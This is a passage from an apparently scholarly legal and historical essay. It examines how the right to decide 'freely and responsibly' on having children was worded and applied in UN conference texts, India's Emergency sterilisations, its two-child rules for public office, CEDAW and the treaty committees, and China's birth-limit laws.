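The enforceable reading allows the community to set a limit. Birke quotes an early statement of it by Lakshmi Menon, India's deputy foreign minister, who argued in 1959 that parents were not entitled to leave the state to look after "an indefinite number of children". The argument has some force where the state pays for food, schools and hospitals, because others then bear part of the cost of the parents' decision. Someone who holds this view can also cite the Plan, which describes population policy as the sovereign right of each nation and states that individual reproductive behaviour and the needs of society "should be reconciled".

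The Plan also invites countries that consider their birth rates harmful to set quantitative goals for 1985. An attempt to remove the date failed by 43 votes to 40. China's delegate called the attempt to impose targets for reducing population growth tantamount to interference in the internal affairs of states. A national goal for the birth rate does not set a maximum for any particular couple. A government could pursue the goal by educating girls and reducing infant mortality, both of which the Plan recommends. To get from a national goal to a family quota, the enforceable reading must also assume that the state may divide its total among households and punish those who exceed their share. The Plan doesn't include that assumption, and it requires population policies to be consistent with "human rights of individual freedom".

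The best support for the child-first reading is that paragraph 14(f) mentions children before the community and is more specific about what parents should consider for the children's sake. But the order of a list is weak evidence of a ranking, and nobody in Bucharest seems to have proposed one.

This reading can give quite different results from the other two. Under it, a rich couple with ten well-loved children may have done nothing wrong, even in a crowded country, while a couple who could not care for one child would have a reason to wait, even in an almost empty one. But it does not settle who should enforce the child's claim. Some might leave that to the parents' conscience. Others might want a court to step in, and they would have to explain how a court can protect a child by preventing her from existing.

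### "In accordance with national needs"

Resolution IX of the World Food Conference, held in Rome in November 1974 during a severe food crisis, cites the consensus reached in Bucharest but changes its terms. In it, governments noted that the world's population had doubled in a single generation and that land and water were limited. They called on everyone to grow more food and distribute it fairly, and, as a longer-term solution, to support "rational population policies". Under these policies, couples should be able to decide the number and spacing of their births "freely and responsibly, in accordance with national needs".

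This version omits individuals, as well as the information, education and means. It also omits the children's needs, so the only needs it mentions to couples are the nation's. In Rome, governments accepted nearly the same idea that Finland had refused six years earlier, when Tunisia wanted parents to decide "within the framework of national objectives".

A defender of the voluntary reading could reply that "in accordance with national needs" describes the policies, not the couples' decisions. The sentence can be read that way, but the phrase comes directly after "freely and responsibly" and more naturally describes the choice. If it does describe the choice, Resolution IX lets the nation's needs help determine which choices couples may make. That contradicts paragraph 29 of the Plan, which requires a state to respect couples' choices whatever its demographic goals are.

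Both texts are non-binding, so neither overrides the other. The Plan is the better guide to what governments thought the right involved, since they had spent days arguing over its wording, whereas Resolution IX comes between a resolution on women and food and one on pesticides. But governments endorsed "freely and responsibly" in both August and November and attached opposite instructions to it, which is a reason to be cautious about the consensus that Wahren remembers.

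### Mexico City, 1975 and 1984

The next change came at the World Conference of the International Women's Year, in Mexico City in 1975. The new version, as quoted in *Respecting Human Rights in Population Policies*, keeps the words "freely and responsibly" and extends the right of couples and individuals to include deciding "whether or not to have children". The earlier versions had not excluded a decision to have none, but a right to space one's children does little for people who don't want any. The new words made it harder for a government worried about a shrinking population to treat parenthood as a duty.

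With the addition, "responsibly" also applies to the decision to become a parent at all. Someone who holds the child-first reading can ask whether a person should have even one child, not only whether she should have another. The 1975 sentence does not repeat the Bucharest description of what the responsibility takes into account.

*Respecting Human Rights in Population Policies* treats the differences between these early versions as a sign that the right had not yet become customary law. That seems correct. The paper concentrates on the choice between "parents", "couples" and "individuals", but in a single year governments had also disagreed about the more basic question of whether national goals have any bearing on the right.

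The American position had reversed by the International Conference on Population, held in Mexico City in August 1984. The US delegation now argued that there was no global population problem and that free enterprise would relieve the pressures of growth. India's government had meanwhile forced many people to be sterilised. In the Mexico City Declaration, governments affirmed the right to decide "freely, responsibly and without coercion", according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Conference on Population, 1984* (1984).

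The extra words add to "freely", because it is hard to say that someone who faces a penalty for a third child is deciding without coercion. Governments also recommended that family legislation and schemes of incentives and disincentives be "neither coercive nor discriminatory", which is more specific than 1974's general reference to human rights.

The Declaration also changed the explanation of responsibility. It replaced the "needs" of living and future children with their "best interests", a more demanding standard, since a child's basic needs can be met in a way that is far from best for her. It also states that these interests, and the responsibility towards the community, "should be taken into account", without specifying by whom. In the Bucharest sentence, couples and individuals did this. Recommendation 30, in the same report as the Declaration, assigns the task to them again and returns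 to the word "needs".

The commentary on the recommendations comes closer to describing a duty: "Any recognition of rights also implies responsibilities". It adds people's "own situation" to the things they should consider, and suggests that governments could do more to help them decide responsibly. That help might be a clinic, a school lesson, or a visit from an official who has already decided which choice is responsible.

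Recommendation 33 states the voluntary reading more clearly than any of the other texts, describing people's responsibilities towards the community as "assumed freely and without coercion". Governments had previously applied "freely" to the choice about children, but here they applied it to the responsibility itself. This wording allows the community to ask people to accept a responsibility, but not to impose one. Yet the same recommendation urges governments with fertility policies to set quantitative targets, and calls on countries with family planning programmes to set targets "at the operational level", where local staff would have to meet them.

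## India: mass sterilisation and two-child rules for local office

Indian officials had worked to similar targets a decade earlier. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency that lasted 21 months. Her government censored the press and detained nearly 35,000 people without trial, according to the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's information service. Critics of the family planning programme therefore had few safe ways to object when officials began sterilising people by the million.

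### Targets and threats

The central government set each state an annual sterilisation target. The figures appear in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a reply to a parliamentary question that draws on the report of the Shah Commission, the official inquiry into abuses during the Emergency. The national target for 1975-76 was 2,485,000, which the states slightly exceeded. The government raised the target to 4,255,500 for 1976-77, and the states carried out 8,132,209 sterilisations that year, nearly twice the target.

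Delhi performed almost five times its quota of sterilisations that year and Madhya Pradesh nearly four times, while Kerala fell a little short. Haryana's quota had dropped from 74,300 to 52,000, but the state carried out 222,000 operations. So the central targets explain only part of the surge. Much must have depended on how hard state and local officials pushed, and they had political reasons to do so. Aiyar (2025) describes family planning as a preferred tool of Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's younger son, who was trying to consolidate his power in the ruling Congress party.

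Officials threatened some government employees with the loss of their jobs if they refused sterilisation, as Birke notes. In April 1976 the authorities in Delhi began demolishing slums, and at the same time they set up sterilisation camps in the Turkman Gate area of the old city. According to Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation*, police fired on people who resisted, killing more than a dozen in Old Delhi and more than 50 in the northern town of Muzaffarnagar, though these death tolls are uncertain. Prosperous families with private incomes were much harder to threaten, because they didn't depend on the state for a salary or to leave their homes standing.

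The Shah Commission also received 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people. Unmarried people in 1970s India were unlikely to have children, so these operations can't have enforced a duty to stop at two or three. But they did count towards quotas, and an official with a quota to meet has a reason to choose the people least able to refuse, whether or not they have acted irresponsibly.

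### How many were forced?

Birke writes that Gandhi justified "the 8.1 million forced sterilizations" of 1975 to 1977, but that figure is the total for 1976-77 alone. The total for 1975-76 and 1976-77 together is 10,756,964, which slightly overstates the number during the Emergency because India's official year starts in April and the Emergency began in late June.

More importantly, both totals include every sterilisation, voluntary or forced. The member of parliament who put the question in 2025 asked whether government records distinguish the two. The Ministry of Home Affairs replied with targets, totals, complaints and deaths, but gave no such breakdown. Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* describes more than eight million people, mostly men, as having been "cajoled, paid or forced", which groups three very different kinds of treatment together.

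According to Aiyar, India recorded over 1.7 million sterilisations in September 1976, as many as in an average year of the preceding decade. The 1976-77 total was therefore about 6.4 million higher than in a typical earlier year. That difference isn't a count of coerced people, since some of the extra patients may have wanted the operation or the money, and some patients in earlier years may also have been under pressure. But it is hard to see how the number could have risen so fast, in a year of threats and demolitions, unless coercion was very common. The number of forced sterilisations is unknown but probably runs into the millions.

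The Commission also heard of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, or about one for every 6,000 operations if that count is complete. Gandhi lost the 1977 election, partly because of the sterilisations, but returned to power in 1980. Her government then withdrew the Commission's report from circulation, as NZPA-Reuter's *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt* records. The 2025 question also asked about compensation for the victims, but the ministry's reply mentions none.

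### "The human rights of the nation"

Gandhi defended the drive by appealing to human rights. In a 1976 speech to a medical conference, which Birke quotes from the Shah Commission's report, she said that the government should not hesitate to take "steps which might be described as drastic". She said some personal rights had to be "kept in abeyance" for the sake of "the human rights of the nation", which she listed as the right to live and the right to progress.

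This goes beyond the Tehran resolution, which was about individual people's rights to things like food and housing. If a government appeals to those rights, one can ask whether sterilising a particular man in Delhi helps to feed anyone, and usually it makes no noticeable difference. If the nation has rights of its own, the government can defend sterilising him without identifying a person who benefits.

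A defender of Gandhi could reply that one operation makes no difference but eight million might, just as one person's taxes pay for very little. That is a reasonable argument for asking everyone to contribute, but a much worse one for what her officials did. A tax has a basis in law, falls on people according to a rule and takes only money. India had no national law requiring sterilisation, and the burden fell on whoever officials could reach. Without a basis in law, the drive could not be defended under Article 29 of the Universal Declaration either.

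Gandhi later put it more gently. Speaking at the UN in 1983, when she and China's Qian Xinzhong received its population award, she suggested that the community's responsibility to the individual brings down the death rate, and "the individual's responsibility to the community" brings down the birth rate. This is close to the wording that governments had adopted in Bucharest, and it presents having fewer children as a fair return for clinics and clean water. Someone who holds the voluntary reading could accept it, because she did not say who should enforce the individual's responsibility, though her record in office suggests the state would. The exchange also looks less fair to people in slums, who had received the least from the community and were the easiest to coerce.

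### A penalty without surgery

Later governments kept promoting sterilisation but increasingly directed it at women, because the Emergency's campaign against men had been so politically damaging. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a 2015-16 national survey that put female sterilisation at 36 per cent and male at 0.3 per cent, although the operation is easier, cheaper and less risky for men.

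Several states also barred people with larger families from local office. Haryana's Panchayati Raj Act of 1994 disqualified anyone with more than two living children from serving on a panchayat (an elected village or district council) or as a sarpanch (the head of a village council). The legislature allowed a year's grace to avoid penalising couples already expecting a baby. After that, a member who had a third child lost the seat.

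On 30 July 2003, in *Javed & Ors. vs. State of Haryana & Ors* (2003), three judges of the Supreme Court of India dismissed over 200 petitions against the rule from people who had lost their seats or their chance to stand. The petitioners argued, among other things, that the number of children a person has does not affect how well she can run a village. The judges did not dispute this, but replied that the rule was meant to popularise family planning, that panchayats were responsible for carrying out family welfare programmes, and that their leaders should set an example. The petitioners also objected that other politicians were exempt, and the judges answered that a state may introduce a policy in stages, starting at the lowest level of government.

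The judges also declined to consider why the limit was two. They wrote that it "could have been more or less" and that the choice belonged to the legislature, so on this approach a responsible number of children is whatever number the statute sets.

The petitioners' most important argument was that Article 21 of India's constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, includes a freedom to have as many children as one chooses. The judges' first answer was that standing for election is not a fundamental right. A legislature creates that right and may attach conditions to it, they held, so a person who wants a third child remains free to have one and give up the office. By the same logic, a legislature could bar anyone who had ever criticised it and say that critics remained free to criticise. The judges relied on a 1955 case in which the court had upheld a ban on candidates appealing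 to voters by caste, but that ban at least protected the fairness of elections.

The judges' second answer was that population growth justified the rule in any case. India's population had passed a billion and was growing by "one Australia every year", a comparison they took from a newspaper article published three weeks earlier. They admired how China had slowed its growth and warned against "complacence in controlling population in the name of democracy". They also held that fundamental rights must be read together with citizens' duties and the state's goals of social justice. Population planners had used Article 29 of the Universal Declaration similarly. Some petitioners had argued that the rule violated religious freedom because Muslim law permits a man four wives. The judges replied that Muslim law does not require him to marry four women or to have children with each.

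They cited one precedent based partly on the welfare of children. In 1981 the court had upheld an Air India rule that ended an air hostess's employment on her third pregnancy, partly for the sake of her health and "the good upbringing of the children". The rule would have stopped the mother's pay just as she had another child to support, even though the court's reasoning sounds like the child-first reading.

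Frontline, an Indian magazine, complained that the *Javed* judgment might "stymie democratic participation" and negate the goals of the 1994 Cairo population conference, where governments had ruled out coercion. In 2006, according to the Asia Pacific Forum, a working group of India's human rights commission called on states to base their population policies on choice, equity and quality of care. But in February 2024 the Supreme Court of India (2024) relied on *Javed* to uphold a Rajasthan rule that barred people with more than two children from the police. This was a considerably heavier penalty than losing a seat on a village council, because a constable's job is a livelihood.

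### What families did

The petitions are a poor guide to how many people the rules excluded, because they omit anyone who never tried to stand. The rules' design gives a better idea of who was excluded. Older people who had finished having children before the cut-off could serve even if they had six, but younger people were disqualified if they had a third. The limit was the same for rich and poor, but people who expected to rely on their children in old age gave up more by obeying it.

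Some families seem to have tried to get under the limit by giving a child up for adoption. In *Jagat Singh vs State Of Haryana And Ors* (2002), a case about a man elected sarpanch in 2000, the Punjab-Haryana High Court considered whether a person could escape the bar this way. The Supreme Court ruled in *Javed* that they could not, as Rediff's *Over 2 kids, no panchayat post* (2003) reported. Whether such children really moved to another home or did so only on paper, the rule had given parents a reason to part with a child.

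The two-child rule could also give officeholders a reason to disown a child, since having a third could disqualify them. Maharashtra had applied a similar rule since September 2000, with the aim of making parents more responsible. In October 2024 an official there removed Mangala Bhimrao Ingle, the sarpanch of the village of Kakoda, for having a third child. According to LiveLaw, the Bombay High Court found that she had tried to distance herself from the child's birth certificate, which named both parents, and it upheld her removal.

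### Repeal, and a court that changed its mind

Ingle took her case to the Supreme Court. In July 2026, as Yadav reported in *Useless policy*, two judges called Maharashtra's rule "useless" and asked which other states still had one. Lawyers answered in August that seven states had repealed the rule, fifteen had none, and Assam, Goa, Gujarat, Maharashtra, Odisha and Uttarakhand still had it, according to LiveLaw. That covers all 28 of India's states, so Haryana must be among the seven. It dropped its rule in the mid-2000s, as did Himachal Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh. Andhra Pradesh did so in 2024, and the other two are Rajasthan and Telangana.

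In Andhra Pradesh the reason was a fear of too few births. The chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, worried about an ageing population and urged families to have more children. He also suggested a law that would let only people with more than two children stand in local elections. This would have reversed the earlier rule, which barred those same people from standing, and a politician could have justified both laws by citing people's responsibility to the community.

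Yadav's *Laws penalising having more than 2 children have become irrelevant* quotes the two judges' ruling of 4 November 2026. They observed that India's fertility rate had fallen from 3 children per woman in 2003 to 1.9, that the fear of overpopulation behind such laws "has crumbled", and that the law forces "an unconscionable choice between bearing children and democratic participation". In their own words, they stayed the proceedings and referred the matter to a larger bench, although Free Press Journal's *Two-Child Norm May No Longer Be Relevant* reported that they had set aside Ingle's disqualification. *Javed* stands until the larger bench decides, because two judges cannot overrule three.

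The larger bench will have to choose between two reasons for striking the rule down. One is that fertility has fallen, which would mean that the rule was acceptable in 2003 and could become acceptable again, and that Naidu's opposite rule might be acceptable now. The other is that nobody should have to choose between a child and public office. Only this second reason would give parents lasting protection, because it would make the rule wrong even in 2003, however fast the population was growing.

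The judges also warned that such laws could harm women most and restrict their political representation, according to Hindustan Times' *Policies need to be in tune with reality* (2026). India's constitution reserves at least a third of panchayat seats for women, many of whom would otherwise have little chance of winning office. A woman's husband or in-laws may have more say than she does in whether she has a third child, but under these rules she loses her seat whoever decided.

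## The women's convention of 1979: the formula in binding law

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women was the first treaty to include the formula, which appears in its article on equality within marriage and the family. The General Assembly adopted the convention on 18 December 1979, and it took effect in September 1981. It now has 189 parties. Abrams (1996) notes in *Reservations About Women* that the two human rights covenants of 1966 protect the family but do not mention decisions about having children. Before 1981, therefore, no worldwide treaty obliged governments to respect the formula.

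Article 16(1)(e) of the United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women* (1979) requires states to ensure, "on a basis of equality of men and women", that both have "the same rights to decide freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart. Both must also have access to the information, education and means to exercise these rights.

The drafters left out the 1974 explanation of what the responsibility takes into account, so item (e) mentions neither the community nor the needs of children. The items on either side of it, (d) on parents' rights and responsibilities and (f) on guardianship and adoption, both make the interests of the children paramount "in all cases". The drafters may have treated (e) differently because it is mostly about children who do not exist yet, while (d) and (f) concern children who already do. Whatever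 the reason, item (e) gives the child-first reading very little support.

### A freedom, or only equality?

Suppose a government limits every couple to two children and applies the limit equally to husbands and wives. It is not obvious whether this breaches Article 16(1)(e).

The argument that the convention leaves states the power to limit births starts from the words "the same rights". The treaty is about discrimination, which Article 1 defines as a distinction, exclusion or restriction "made on the basis of sex" that impairs women's enjoyment of their rights. A United Nations fact sheet describes the ban on discrimination as the convention's basic legal norm. Governments had also shown in Bucharest that they could write a freedom for everyone, when they declared that all couples and individuals "have the basic right" to decide how many children to have. A state could reasonably have ratified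 a treaty against sex discrimination without expecting to give up its power to limit births.

The case for reading item (e) as protecting a freedom rests on the word *freely*. Men and women must have the same right to decide freely, and if the government decides for both of them, neither has that right. Item (b) of the same article similarly gives women and men the same right "freely to choose a spouse". If equality were enough, a state could assign everyone a spouse by lottery and still comply. A defender of the equality reading could reply that other treaties already forbid forced marriage, so item (b) does not have to. But the same problem arises in the second half of item (e), which covers access to the means of exercising the right to decide. A state that banned contraceptives for everyone would treat the sexes alike, but nobody would have access to those means.

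Much of the freedom can also be derived from equality itself. According to *Breaking Ground 2018* (2019), by the legal advocacy group the Center for Reproductive Rights, almost all treaty bodies accept that reproductive rights require substantive equality, which means equal outcomes and not just identical rules. In a separate paper, the Center argues that women do not have this equality unless they can make important life decisions without coercion. A two-child limit may be neutral on paper, but women are the ones who become pregnant, and officials will tend to enforce the limit on women's bodies. India's officials did much the same when they turned from sterilising men to sterilising women.

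Abrams reads Article 1 more narrowly, as covering only laws that discriminate on their face. On this reading, a neutral law with unequal effects would violate the convention only if it breached another article. This is hard to reconcile with Article 1's definition of discrimination, which covers restrictions with the "effect or purpose" of impairing women's rights.

If a government fined both parents the same share of their income for a third child, and the fine burdened them equally, it would not violate even substantive equality. Only the word "freely" could rule out the fine. On balance the freedom reading is better, because the equality reading would make "freely" redundant.

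### What the committees have said

The convention's treaty body, the CEDAW Committee, adopted the freedom reading without discussing the alternative. Its *Equality in marriage and family relations* (1994), also called General Recommendation 21, has three paragraphs on Article 16(1)(e). In the first, the committee explains that women are entitled to decide because bearing and raising children affects their education, work, and physical and mental health. In the second, it mentions forced pregnancies, abortions and sterilisations, and concludes that decisions about having children should preferably involve the spouse or partner but must not "be limited by spouse, parent, partner or Government". In the third, it observes that voluntary family planning improves the health of the whole family and helps protect the environment.

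The second paragraph addresses what happens when a couple disagree, which the Bucharest text had left open. Equal rights alone would produce a deadlock. The committee gives neither partner a veto over the other, and its reasons favour the woman, since she bears most of the consequences. *Respecting Human Rights in Population Policies* describes the kind of case the committee had in mind. Dellnoor, a 27-year-old mother of six in Dhaka, wanted to use contraceptives, but her husband forbade it. "It's not my decision," she said. Bangladesh had some of the world's best family planning programmes at the time, but they were of no use to her.

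None of the three paragraphs uses the word "responsibly". The only responsibilities they mention are bearing and raising children, which the committee treats as a reason for giving women the decision. Cook uses the word in a third way when she describes a modern emphasis on respecting and equipping women to be "responsible decisionmakers". Laws that required a husband's permission for contraception or sterilisation had treated women as if they were not. On this view, "responsibly" describes an ability that women have and that earlier laws did not recognise, rather than a limit on what they may choose.

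In an earlier recommendation on violence against women, which the compilation *Health* reprints in part, the committee found that compulsory sterilisation or abortion infringes women's right to decide on the number and spacing of their children. In 2006 it applied this to an individual complaint, *A.S. v. Hungary*. Doctors had sterilised a Roma woman during an emergency caesarean, after she signed a form that referred to the operation by a Latin word she did not understand. The committee found that Hungary had violated Article 16(1)(e), and it did not need to compare her treatment with any man's.

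The Human Rights Committee reached a similar result from a different treaty. Article 23 of the Covenant contains only the older right to marry and found a family, without "freely" or "responsibly". In *CCPR General comment No. 19* (1990), the committee took this right to imply, "in principle", the possibility to procreate, and added that family planning policies should "not be discriminatory or compulsory". The committee thus held that the right to found a family restricts population policy, a question nobody had discussed in 1948.

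"Compulsory" clearly covers forced sterilisation and a legal maximum on the number of children. The general comment does not specify which payments or penalties, if any, also count as compulsory. Abrams argues that a state offering an impoverished family a year's wages for a sterilisation isn't offering a real choice. But a small tax allowance for small families also influences people, and few would call it compulsory.

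The dispute over Article 16(1)(e) matters less for a state that has ratified both treaties, because the Covenant can protect the freedom to decide and the convention can ensure that women and men have it equally. It matters more for China, whose birth limits the CEDAW Committee has criticised, because China ratified the convention in 1980 but has never ratified the Covenant.

### How much the interpretations count

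Neither treaty gives its committee the power to issue binding interpretations, so Zampas and Nihlén (2025) overstate the case in *The State of International Human Rights Law on Sexual and Reproductive Health* when they call the committees' general comments, observations on particular countries and decisions on complaints "sources of binding international law". In an introduction that the United Nations has reprinted, the Human Rights Committee itself gave its comments the modest purpose of pointing out common shortcomings in states' reports, suggesting improvements and encouraging states to promote human rights.

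The comments also carry more weight than mere opinion. In 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the judges of the International Court of Justice wrote that they should ascribe "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the Covenant, although they were not obliged to follow it. In 2021 they declined to follow another committee's interpretation of the treaty on racial discrimination. A government can therefore dispute General Recommendation 21, but it needs a better reading of the treaty, and one is not easy to find in the text of Article 16(1)(e).

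Governments have been able to avoid the obligation more simply by entering a reservation when they ratify the treaty, a statement that they do not accept a particular provision. Abrams reports that about a third of the convention's parties had made substantive reservations by the mid-1990s, even though Article 28 forbids any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Bangladesh, for example, did not accept Article 2, the general duty to eliminate discrimination, because it considered it contrary to Islamic law. The CEDAW Committee noted "with alarm" how many states had reservations to Article 16.

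Enforcement was weak as well. When Abrams wrote, the convention's only enforcement mechanism was a requirement that governments report on themselves, normally every four years. Under a later optional protocol, individuals can complain to the committee, as A.S. did, and the committee can conduct inquiries, but only if the state concerned has accepted these procedures.

### Two later treaties

In 2006 governments used the formula again in the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 23 recognises the rights of disabled people "to decide freely and responsibly" on the number and spacing of their children. It also requires states to ensure that disabled people, including children, "retain their fertility on an equal basis with others".

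That second requirement responds to a long history of forced sterilisation. Zampas and Nihlén include disabled people among the groups that have suffered coercive family planning, along with Indigenous, Roma and poor women and women living with HIV. Officials who sterilised disabled people often claimed these people would be unfit parents or their children would burden society. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia sterilisation law on similar grounds.

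This makes "responsibly" a risky word to keep. An official could argue that a woman with an intellectual disability cannot decide responsibly and therefore doesn't have the right. The rest of Article 23 blocks most of this argument. She has her rights on an equal basis with others, so a state can't make her pass a test of responsibility that other people don't have to take. The article also obliges states to help disabled people with their child-raising responsibilities, so if she would struggle to look after a baby, the state's first duty is to assist her.

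The African Union took a different approach in its 2003 protocol on the rights of women in Africa. Article 14 gives women "the right to control their fertility" and the right to decide whether to have children, how many and how far apart. It omits both "freely" and "responsibly". The protocol places these rights under women's health, not under marriage, and gives them to women directly, with no comparison to men, so the question of whether the right is only a right to equality does not arise.

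The protocol's omission of "responsibly" probably changes very little in law, because no treaty that contains the word gives states a power to enforce it. But under the protocol, a minister defending a limit of three children could not claim to be holding women to a condition written into the right itself.

She could still turn to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981, which the protocol supplements. Article 27 of the Charter gives people duties towards their family and society and requires them to exercise their rights with due regard to "the common interest". The Charter could therefore support some of the limits that "responsibly" might support in the women's convention. A court would have to decide whether such general duties can justify limiting a specific right, much as with Article 29 of the Universal Declaration. The omission of "freely" probably changes little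 either, because a woman is not deciding if she has to choose what her government tells her to.

### Three constitutions

National constitutions vary more. Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution included a right to decide freely on having children, but omitted the word "responsibly". It allowed restrictions only to protect health, so a government would have had to amend the constitution to restrict the right for demographic reasons.

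Mexico amended its constitution in the same year. *Respecting Human Rights in Population Policies* quotes Article 4 as giving "every person" the right to decide in a "free, responsible and informed manner". In Mexico's version the right belongs to individuals, so a husband and wife each have it. The word "informed" also suggests that one way to make decisions more responsible, without taking them away from anyone, is to make sure people know what they are choosing.

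Brazil's constitution of 1988 makes family planning "a free choice of the couple", based on human dignity and "responsible parenthood". The state must provide education and scientific resources, and neither official nor private bodies may use coercion. Responsibility is a principle behind the right, and the ban on coercion means that no official can enforce it, so the constitution adopts the voluntary reading. Brazil's text is the only one of the three that gives the choice to the couple, so a woman like Dellnoor would have less protection there than in Mexico.

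### Has the formula become customary law?

The United States signed the women's convention but has never ratified it, and many other countries were not parties in 1995, when Jill Bracken wrote *Respecting Human Rights in Population Policies*. Bracken argued that the formula had come to bind all states anyway, because it had become customary international law.

She therefore had to show that states followed a consistent practice and that they did so out of a sense of legal obligation. She acknowledged that governments rarely explain their motives, but held that lawyers may infer a sense of obligation from what states do. A practice need not be universal or very old.

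Bracken noted that governments had repeated the formula since 1968, that its wording had become more stable, and that 179 states had joined the consensus at the 1994 Cairo population conference. In 1988, only seven of 170 countries restricted access to contraceptives, while 146 governments supported family planning services directly or indirectly. She concluded that nearly every country supported the right.

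The figures on contraceptives are good evidence that states accepted the part of the formula about information and means, but not that they accepted the freedom to decide. A government that wants to cap births has good reason to hand out contraceptives, so a country with a strict quota would count in Bracken's figures as a supporter of reproductive choice.

Her own examples are also hard to reconcile with the claim that governments consistently follow the right. She describes compulsory measures in China, forced sterilisation in India, and Indonesian "safaris" in which soldiers accompanied family planning workers into villages. These three countries had about two-fifths of the world's population. She also regards financial incentives as violations, and gives examples from several more countries, such as South Korea's preferential housing loans for two-child families after sterilisation. She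 concludes that governments have "consistently violated" the right.

Bracken could reply that breaking a rule does not abolish it. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, the defence tends to confirm that the rule exists. States that deny using coercion, as China did, similarly seem to accept that coercion would be wrong.

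That reply works well for forced sterilisation and forced abortion, which hardly any government defends openly. It works badly for incentives, which governments have defended openly and which they expressly allowed, within limits, at Bucharest and again in 1984. Bracken also applies a stricter standard to abortion. Only 18 of 82 countries in a UN survey allowed it on request, and she takes such differences between national laws as proof that no customary right to abortion exists. If disagreement between states defeats a customary right to abortion, it should also count against a customary right to be free from incentives.

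More importantly, she analyses "freely" at length but never explains "responsibly", though the rule she thinks binds all states contains both words. A government with a quota could accept her whole argument and claim that it was only requiring couples to decide responsibly. By the court's reasoning in 1986, that defence would even help to confirm the formula as law. So even if the formula were customary law, that would not settle whether a state may limit births. A narrower rule against physically forcing people to be sterilised or to end a pregnancy has a much stronger claim to be customary law, and it does not depend on what "responsibly" means.

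### The committees' standards in 2025

Zampas, a legal scholar, and Nihlén, a human rights adviser at the World Health Organization, reviewed what UN human rights bodies had published on reproductive health from 1999 to June 2025. They found that the committees had kept reinforcing their earlier standards and not retreated on any issue. Under these standards, contraception must be voluntary and fully informed, and states should remove requirements for a spouse's or parent's consent.

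The survey describes the right as one "to decide the number and spacing of one's children", without the word "responsibly". Elsewhere, it lists "responsible parenthood" among the subjects that sexuality education should cover, and says young men should have the information and services to take responsibility for preventing unintended pregnancies. Both fit the voluntary reading, since a school can teach responsibility without punishing anyone who ignores the lesson.

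The omission of "responsibly" is weak evidence about the law. Zampas and Nihlén were summarising a long list of rights in a few words each, they also left out "freely", and the treaties still contain both words. But the omission does suggest that specialists can now describe the right without feeling that they have left out a condition.

They also see the right expanding in a way the population planners of 1968 did not have in mind. Human rights bodies have begun to require states to include assisted reproduction, such as fertility treatment, in their health services and to remove excessive restrictions on it. These standards are less developed than those on contraception, but under them a government may have to help people have the children they want, as well as leave them free to decide.

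## China: a legal duty to limit births, and its reversal

In September 1980 China's Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child, and some provinces were already penalising couples who had more. China went on to apply birth limits to more people than any other country. Its government also wrote the fullest official defence of reading "responsibly" as an enforceable duty, relying on the sentence governments had adopted in Bucharest.

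### A right and a duty in the same article

Article 49 of China's 1982 constitution gives husband and wife a duty to practise family planning, and Article 25 commits the state to promoting it so that population growth fits the country's economic and social plans. The constitution does not include a right to decide how many children to have. Article 17 of the National People's Congress' *Population and Family Planning Law of the People's Republic of China* (2001) later gave all citizens a "right to reproduction", along with an "obligation to practise family planning according to law".

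Article 18 describes the policy as "advocating one child per couple", which sounds like persuasion, but the law also set penalties. A couple could ask to have a second child if they met their province's conditions. Under Article 41, anyone who had a child outside these rules owed a "social maintenance fee", which the authorities could go to court to collect. Article 42 added a disciplinary penalty at work.

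In Article 17 of the law, the words "according to law" describe only the duty. In the *Measures for Administration of Collection of Social Maintenance Fees*, issued in 2002 by the State Council, China's cabinet, they also describe the right, so citizens have a right to have children in accordance with the law. Under Article 17, the state restricts a right that the couple has, whereas under the *Measures* the couple never had a right to an unauthorised child, so the state has no restriction to justify.

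Local officials applied the limits through birth permits, which couples needed before having a child. The conditions for a second permit varied widely. According to the Chinese government's white paper *Family Planning in China* (1995), the rules were stricter in the cities, some rural couples with "actual difficulties" could have two children, ethnic minorities had looser limits, and Tibetan farmers and herders had no limits. In most provinces, rural couples could qualify for a second child if their first was a girl. In 1990 the fertility rate was 1.26 children per woman in the cities and 2.8 in the countryside, so "one-child policy" was never an accurate name for the rules as a whole.

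### The price of a second child

In 2014 the authorities in Shenzhen charged a couple 267,918 yuan (US$43,450) for having a second child. The case appears in *One Year Later, Initial Impact of China's Population Planning Policy Adjustment*, by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. Under the 2002 rules, provinces based the fee on average local income per person and adjusted it for the parents' actual income. The couple's fee was exactly six times Shenzhen's 2013 average disposable income of 44,653 yuan per person, or three times for each parent.

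A couple with one child and average incomes would have had about 134,000 yuan a year. The fee would have equalled two years of that income, so if they had saved a fifth of it, they would have needed ten years to pay.

The 1995 white paper describes an earlier version of the charge as "a certain compensation to society" and promises that it will "in no way affect the family's basic livelihood". Compensation does not explain this fee very well, though the idea is reasonable where the state pays for schools and clinics. A first child costs the public about as much as a second, but parents owed nothing for the first. Disciplining a parent at work also compensates no one. Rich parents could treat the fee as the price of having another child. The film director Zhang Yimou paid about 7.5 million yuan in 2014 for having three children.

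### The government's argument

The State Council Information Office's *Human Rights in China* (1991) has a chapter on family planning, but the 1995 white paper makes the case more fully. It begins with China's 1.2 billion people, its farmland on only a tenth of the territory, and its 70 million people in poverty. It then quotes the 1974 sentence, including the explanation of what responsibility takes into account. It also quotes the 1984 line that "Any recognition of rights also implies responsibilities" and a similar passage that governments had just adopted in Cairo.

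The Chinese government concludes from these texts that its programme conforms to international principles. It argues that there are no "rights apart from duties", that it "has to limit the number of births of its citizens", and that this is "a duty incumbent on each citizen". It warns that if a crowded developing country "unduly emphasized" the freedom of couples, the population would grow without limit and most people, including newborn babies, would suffer. The government thus appeals to the interests of children in general, but does not consider what a particular couple could offer their own children.

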